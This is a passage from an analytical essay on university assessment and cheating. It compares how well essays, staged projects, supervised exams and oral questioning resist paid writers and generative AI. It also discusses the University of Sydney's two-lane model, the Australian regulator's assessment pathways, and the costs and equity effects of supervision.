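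This refutes the claim that realism keeps a task safe, but we can't tell from it whether realism reduces the risk. Suppose a fifth of the orders were for realistic tasks. Those tasks would be safer than average if they made up two-fifths of all the tasks lecturers set, but riskier if they made up only a tenth. Nobody knows what proportion of tasks are realistic. The detected cases also over-represent tasks where markers can easily spot cheating.

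Bretag and Harper concluded that lecturers can't "design out" contract cheating and should choose tasks mainly for what students learn from them. Even reflective writing was for sale. Sweeney, who taught the York course with the restricted reading list, mentions advertisements for reflective statements alongside universities' Facebook pages.

### Cheating in exams

The Australian students reported more cheating by third parties in exams than in essays, which weakens the case for moving students into an exam hall. Seven of the ten most common kinds of contract cheating they reported involved secret help in exams, according to Times Higher Education, while all ten kinds that staff most often detected involved assignments. Staff detected sham essays at twice the rate that students admitted to them. That ratio can't be a detection rate, because one lecturer sees many students' work, but the contrast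 with exams is large enough to matter.

Harper and colleagues also found that staff caught relatively more cheating in tasks with a lot of writing, whether or not students were supervised. Students find other ways to cheat in practical exams. Harper described dental students smuggling fake teeth into the exam room.

The most complete way to cheat in an exam is to send someone else to sit it. Bretag and colleagues list several scandals from the years around their survey, including one over impersonation that the broadcaster SBS exposed under the title "Pens for Hire". UNSW had six proven cases of impersonation in 2023, which could mean that it is rare or that invigilators seldom notice it.

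Exams taken at home are much less secure. *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams* (Newton and Essex, 2023) pooled 25 samples totaling 4,672 students and found that 44.7% admitted to cheating in an online exam. The share was 29.9% in samples from before the pandemic and 54.7% in those from during it.

The rise is plausible, but the evidence has the same faults as the surveys of bought essays. Different students answered in the two periods, the average sample had 189 people, and at least 23 of the 25 were convenience samples. The figures also cover any kind of cheating, including looking at one's notes, so they aren't comparable with rates of contract cheating. The most common reason students gave for cheating was that they had the opportunity. This fits routine activity theory and suggests that many students who would never pay for an essay will cheat when it is free and nobody is watching.

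### The same formats against AI

No experiment has compared all the main formats, so the ratings below are judgements.

| Format | Against a paid writer | Against current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home essay | Weak | Very weak |
| Personalised task | Fair | Weak |
| Reflection on a placement | Fair | Weak, unless someone who was there checks it |
| Project with drafts written at home | Fair | Weak |
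| Project with some stages done in class | Good | Good for those stages |
| Supervised exam | Good, apart from impersonation and hidden devices | Good while invigilators can keep devices out |
| Oral questioning in person | Good | Good |
| Oral questioning by video | Fairly good | Uncertain and getting weaker |

Personalised tasks used to make cheating harder because the student had to send the writer a dataset, a case file or seminar notes, explain them, and hope that the writer understood. Pasting the same material into a chatbot takes seconds. Personalised tasks still stop students from copying each other, but they no longer stop someone who never attended the class from cheating.

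Reflective writing about a placement was hard to outsource because only the student had been there. A model can invent a difficult conversation with a patient, and a marker who wasn't on the ward can't tell that it never happened, though the student's supervisor might. The security comes from the supervisor watching the student work, so it would make sense to give more of the marks for the observed work and fewer for the reflection.

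Staged projects, in which students hand in an outline and drafts before the final version, were inconvenient for essay mills because the student had to go back to the seller at each stage. Sweeney's course used a version of this, in which students followed the reading-list rule and also got feedback on a one-page outline listing their main sources. He suspected fewer essays of being bought, but about 40% of students still failed. He thinks the students most likely to use an essay mill are very weak and otherwise submit poor essays of their own. If so, the design deterred cheating but didn't teach those students to write a passable essay.

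A student can easily get each stage from AI by asking for an outline, then a rough draft, then a better one that responds to the lecturer's feedback. The writing history is no safeguard either, since the programs that Constantin describes can fake it, and an AI agent can submit each stage. The Australian regulator, TEQSA, encourages universities to look at how students learn as well as what they produce. But its *Assuring quality learning in a gen AI-integrated future* (2025) cautions that a visible process isn't automatically enough to show that a student has learned.

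Supervision has the best evidence behind it, since signs of outside help in the mathematics placement test appeared only among students who took it at home. But AI makes it easier to cheat in an exam hall too. The hidden cameras on sale in Sydney need a person outside to answer the questions, and that person can refuse, make mistakes or blackmail the candidate. A model could do the same job for almost nothing, though the student would still risk getting caught bringing a device past an invigilator.

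Oral questioning is the hardest format to outsource, as long as it isn't just a presentation, because a script can't cover follow-up questions. Bretag pointed out that someone else can do the research and make the slides for a presentation, and that lecturers often excuse a stiff delivery as nerves. The company that took Joey Sanchez's course also supplied slides and a script, but it wouldn't appear live.

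Misconduct interviews test whether a student understands the work rather than whether they wrote it. That matters little when the interview is itself the assessment, because the examiner wants to measure understanding. But if the interview is held by video, the examiner again can't be sure whose answers they are hearing. At a staff meeting in April 2025, the University of Sydney (2025) presented a case in which AI transcribed an online oral exam and helped with the answers.

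### Announcing a rule or changing the task

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, divide universities' responses to AI into two types. Discursive changes only give students instructions, which they can ignore. Structural changes alter the task itself, so they work whether or not students cooperate.

*Assessment in the age of AI* (Stuff, 2025) gives examples of discursive and structural changes. Telling students that they may use AI only to edit a take-home essay is discursive. Replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks, where the lecturer can see the work develop, is structural. For a programming assignment, banning AI is discursive, and holding a live, assessed conversation about the student's choices is structural.

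Corbin and colleagues consider most of what universities have done to be discursive. The best-known example is the traffic light system, in which red means no AI, yellow means limited help and green means students may use it fully. New York City's public schools adopted one in March 2026, according to a commentary by Potkalitsky that is also titled *Talk is cheap*. Corbin and colleagues say such schemes create an "enforcement illusion" because they look like a system with real enforcement behind it, so a lecturer who labels an essay "red" may believe it is now secure.

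The AI Assessment Scale is a more detailed scheme of this kind. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* lists its levels, which start with no AI in a controlled environment. The next levels allow AI for planning and then for editing, and a higher one has students critique content that AI generates. The lowest level is structural, because it specifies supervision, and a level that lets students use AI however they like needs no enforcement. The levels in between are hard to enforce. On a take-home essay, nothing prevents a student who may use AI for planning from having it write the whole text, and detectors are poor at telling work that AI has polished from work that it has written.

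An unenforced limit can also penalise the students who respect it. AI answers got better marks than students' own in the Reading experiment, so a student who obeys a ban may get a lower mark than classmates who ignore it.

Corbin and colleagues are right that a university can't trust a mark just because it announced a rule, but the rule may still have an effect. Students who had never paid for work said morality was their main reason for not doing so, and someone who wants to behave well needs to know what the lecturer considers wrong. Clear levels may also help staff and students talk about AI, which is one of the aims of the scale's designers. And a rule gives a panel something to apply when a student admits breaking it.

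Carrigan (2026), who writes about technology in universities, has a more practical objection. He has some sympathy with the argument for structural change, but he thinks the change will take so long, with so little money, that trust in degrees could collapse first. He asks how universities can use discursive measures in the meantime without letting them displace the redesign of assessment.

### Two lanes at Sydney

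The University of Sydney has decided not to set limits on AI that it can't enforce. *The Sydney Assessment Framework* sorts every assessment into one of two "lanes". A secure assessment is supervised in person, and the examiner decides whether to allow AI. An open assessment has no such supervision, and lecturers can't ban or restrict AI in it. The university says it reclassified its assessments in time for the second semester of 2025.

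Secure assessments can be practical tests, supervised placements or conversations in which a student applies what they have learned to a realistic situation, as well as written exams. They can also allow AI. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* gives the example of an architecture student who meets a mock client, in a field where firms already use image generators to develop ideas.

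In the same document, the university rejects traffic-light rules for AI use in open work. It argues that any restriction it can't enforce makes the assessment less valid, and that lecturers should let students choose any AI tools and advise them on which choices help them learn. It makes no exception for online quizzes taken at home, because browser plug-ins can answer the questions without anyone noticing.

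Most assessed work at Sydney happens outside exams and tests. In 2024 students submitted 2.2 million pieces of work and sat about 220,000 final exams and 67,000 tests during semester, or roughly one exam or test for every eight submissions. Supervised class tasks and placements would add to the number of secure assessments, but a degree could still depend largely on open work.

How much the open work counts therefore matters a great deal. Suppose open work makes up 60% of a course's mark, and a student who has AI do all of it gets 85 for it but scores 35 in the supervised part. Her overall mark is 65, a comfortable pass, although she has shown little knowledge of her own. If she also has to pass the supervised part, she fails. The university says that some disciplines are considering such "hurdles", perhaps with open work marked only as pass or fail. Without a hurdle or a large weight on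 secure work, she could still pass despite the division into lanes.

In the earlier inequality, a hurdle reduces the benefit of cheating rather than raising the expected penalty, because a student who skips the learning now will need it later. The university says that students who bypass the learning will fail the assessment of it, but this deters only students who expect to fail.

As a side effect, recorded AI cheating at Sydney should fall even if students use AI as much as before, because having a chatbot write an open essay would no longer count as AI cheating. Paying a person to write it would presumably still be contract cheating. Sydney's case counts from before and after the change won't be comparable.

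Other Australian universities have adopted the model, according to The Sydney Morning Herald. Since January 2026, Curtin University in Perth has let lecturers restrict AI only in supervised assessments. It switched off Turnitin's AI detector at the same time.

### The regulator's three pathways

Australia's regulator has moved in the same direction without making any one model compulsory. It commissioned a guide, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, from Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), including Dawson and Liu. They write that detecting AI use "with certainty" is "all but impossible". The best detectors do well in tests, but even they don't offer certainty.

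Lodge and colleagues base their advice on a legal standard under which universities must show that students have achieved what the degree promises. A university can meet it by supervising students, by setting tasks where using AI doesn't change what students must show, or by allowing AI within limits. They add that allowing any AI use generally means allowing it for the whole task, so setting limits is rarely an option for work done at home. They then describe three pathways.

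| Pathway | Where students prove what they know | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole degree | At several supervised points across the degree | Fewer supervised tasks; suits professional degrees | Needs close coordination; few examples in flexible degrees |
| Every unit | In at least one supervised task per unit, which they must pass | Quick to introduce and easy to explain to employers | Dozens of tasks to secure, each by a different coordinator |
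| A mixture | In groups of units, such as a major or a year | Universities can introduce it in stages | May confuse students and leave gaps |

The whole-degree pathway looks best suited to medicine or engineering, where students take much the same units in the same order. It seems harder to apply to an arts student who combines history, statistics and Japanese. For that student, a supervised task in each unit is clumsier but more likely to cover what she has studied.

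### What supervision costs

Oral exams are expensive mainly because they take staff time. If 200 students each have a 15-minute oral, with five minutes between candidates, the exams take about 67 hours of staff time with one examiner and 133 with two. The oral adds less work if it replaces an essay, since marking 200 essays at 20 minutes each also takes about 67 hours. It adds more if students can resit.

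The choice of pathway matters even more. In a degree of 24 units, a 15-minute oral in every unit takes six hours per student, while a 30-minute oral at the end of each of three years takes an hour and a half. For 1,000 students, that is 6,000 hours compared with 1,500. But each yearly oral counts for much more, so one poor performance could hold a student back a year. Sydney suggests giving students practice and several attempts, which would use up some of the hours saved.

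Disabled students may lose more than others from supervised assessment. *The off-ramp*, an essay criticising Sydney's model, argues that the model will roll back inclusive education because only supervised tasks will count as proof that a student deserves the degree. Extra time or a separate room helps many students in an exam, but it does less for someone whose illness lets them work for only an hour on a good day, or for someone with a stammer who faces an oral. Sydney also notes that AI is being added to hearing aids, which an invigilator can't simply confiscate. Lodge and colleagues share part of the concern and warn that staff may fall back on familiar timed exams, which would reduce the variety of assessment and make existing inequities worse.

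Universities could avoid some travel and inconvenience by supervising students through a webcam. Newton and Essex found limited data suggesting that this reduces cheating. They also cite research in which students felt under surveillance and worried about false accusations and technical failures. In 2022 an American court ruled that scanning a student's room before an online exam was unconstitutional, though the case was still under way when they wrote.

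Students on fully online degrees are the hardest to accommodate. Lodge and colleagues say that universities need to examine these degrees carefully, because AI, including deepfakes, casts doubt on any task done remotely. Many online students could travel to a test centre a few times a year, but some chose online study because a job, a child or a disability makes travel difficult.

A two-hour supervised session can't show whether a student can plan a three-month project, abandon a bad idea and work through several drafts. A critic in Future Campus' *Protecting Integrity but Losing Learning?* argues that no single assessment can capture everything students know and can do. Sydney's best answer is to have students do a project or presentation with whatever tools they like, then answer questions about it in person. The questions can establish whether a student understands the project, but they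 are less good at showing whether she could have done it alone, which matters more in some subjects than in others.

Sydney's new categories let the university measure some of this with little extra work, by comparing each student's marks for open and secure work on the same material and checking whether the gap is growing. To test the reform, it could introduce the new supervised tasks in a random half of its majors a year before the others, then give students in both groups the same kind of supervised test at the end. If students who expect to face questions do more of the open work themselves, they should do better in that test.
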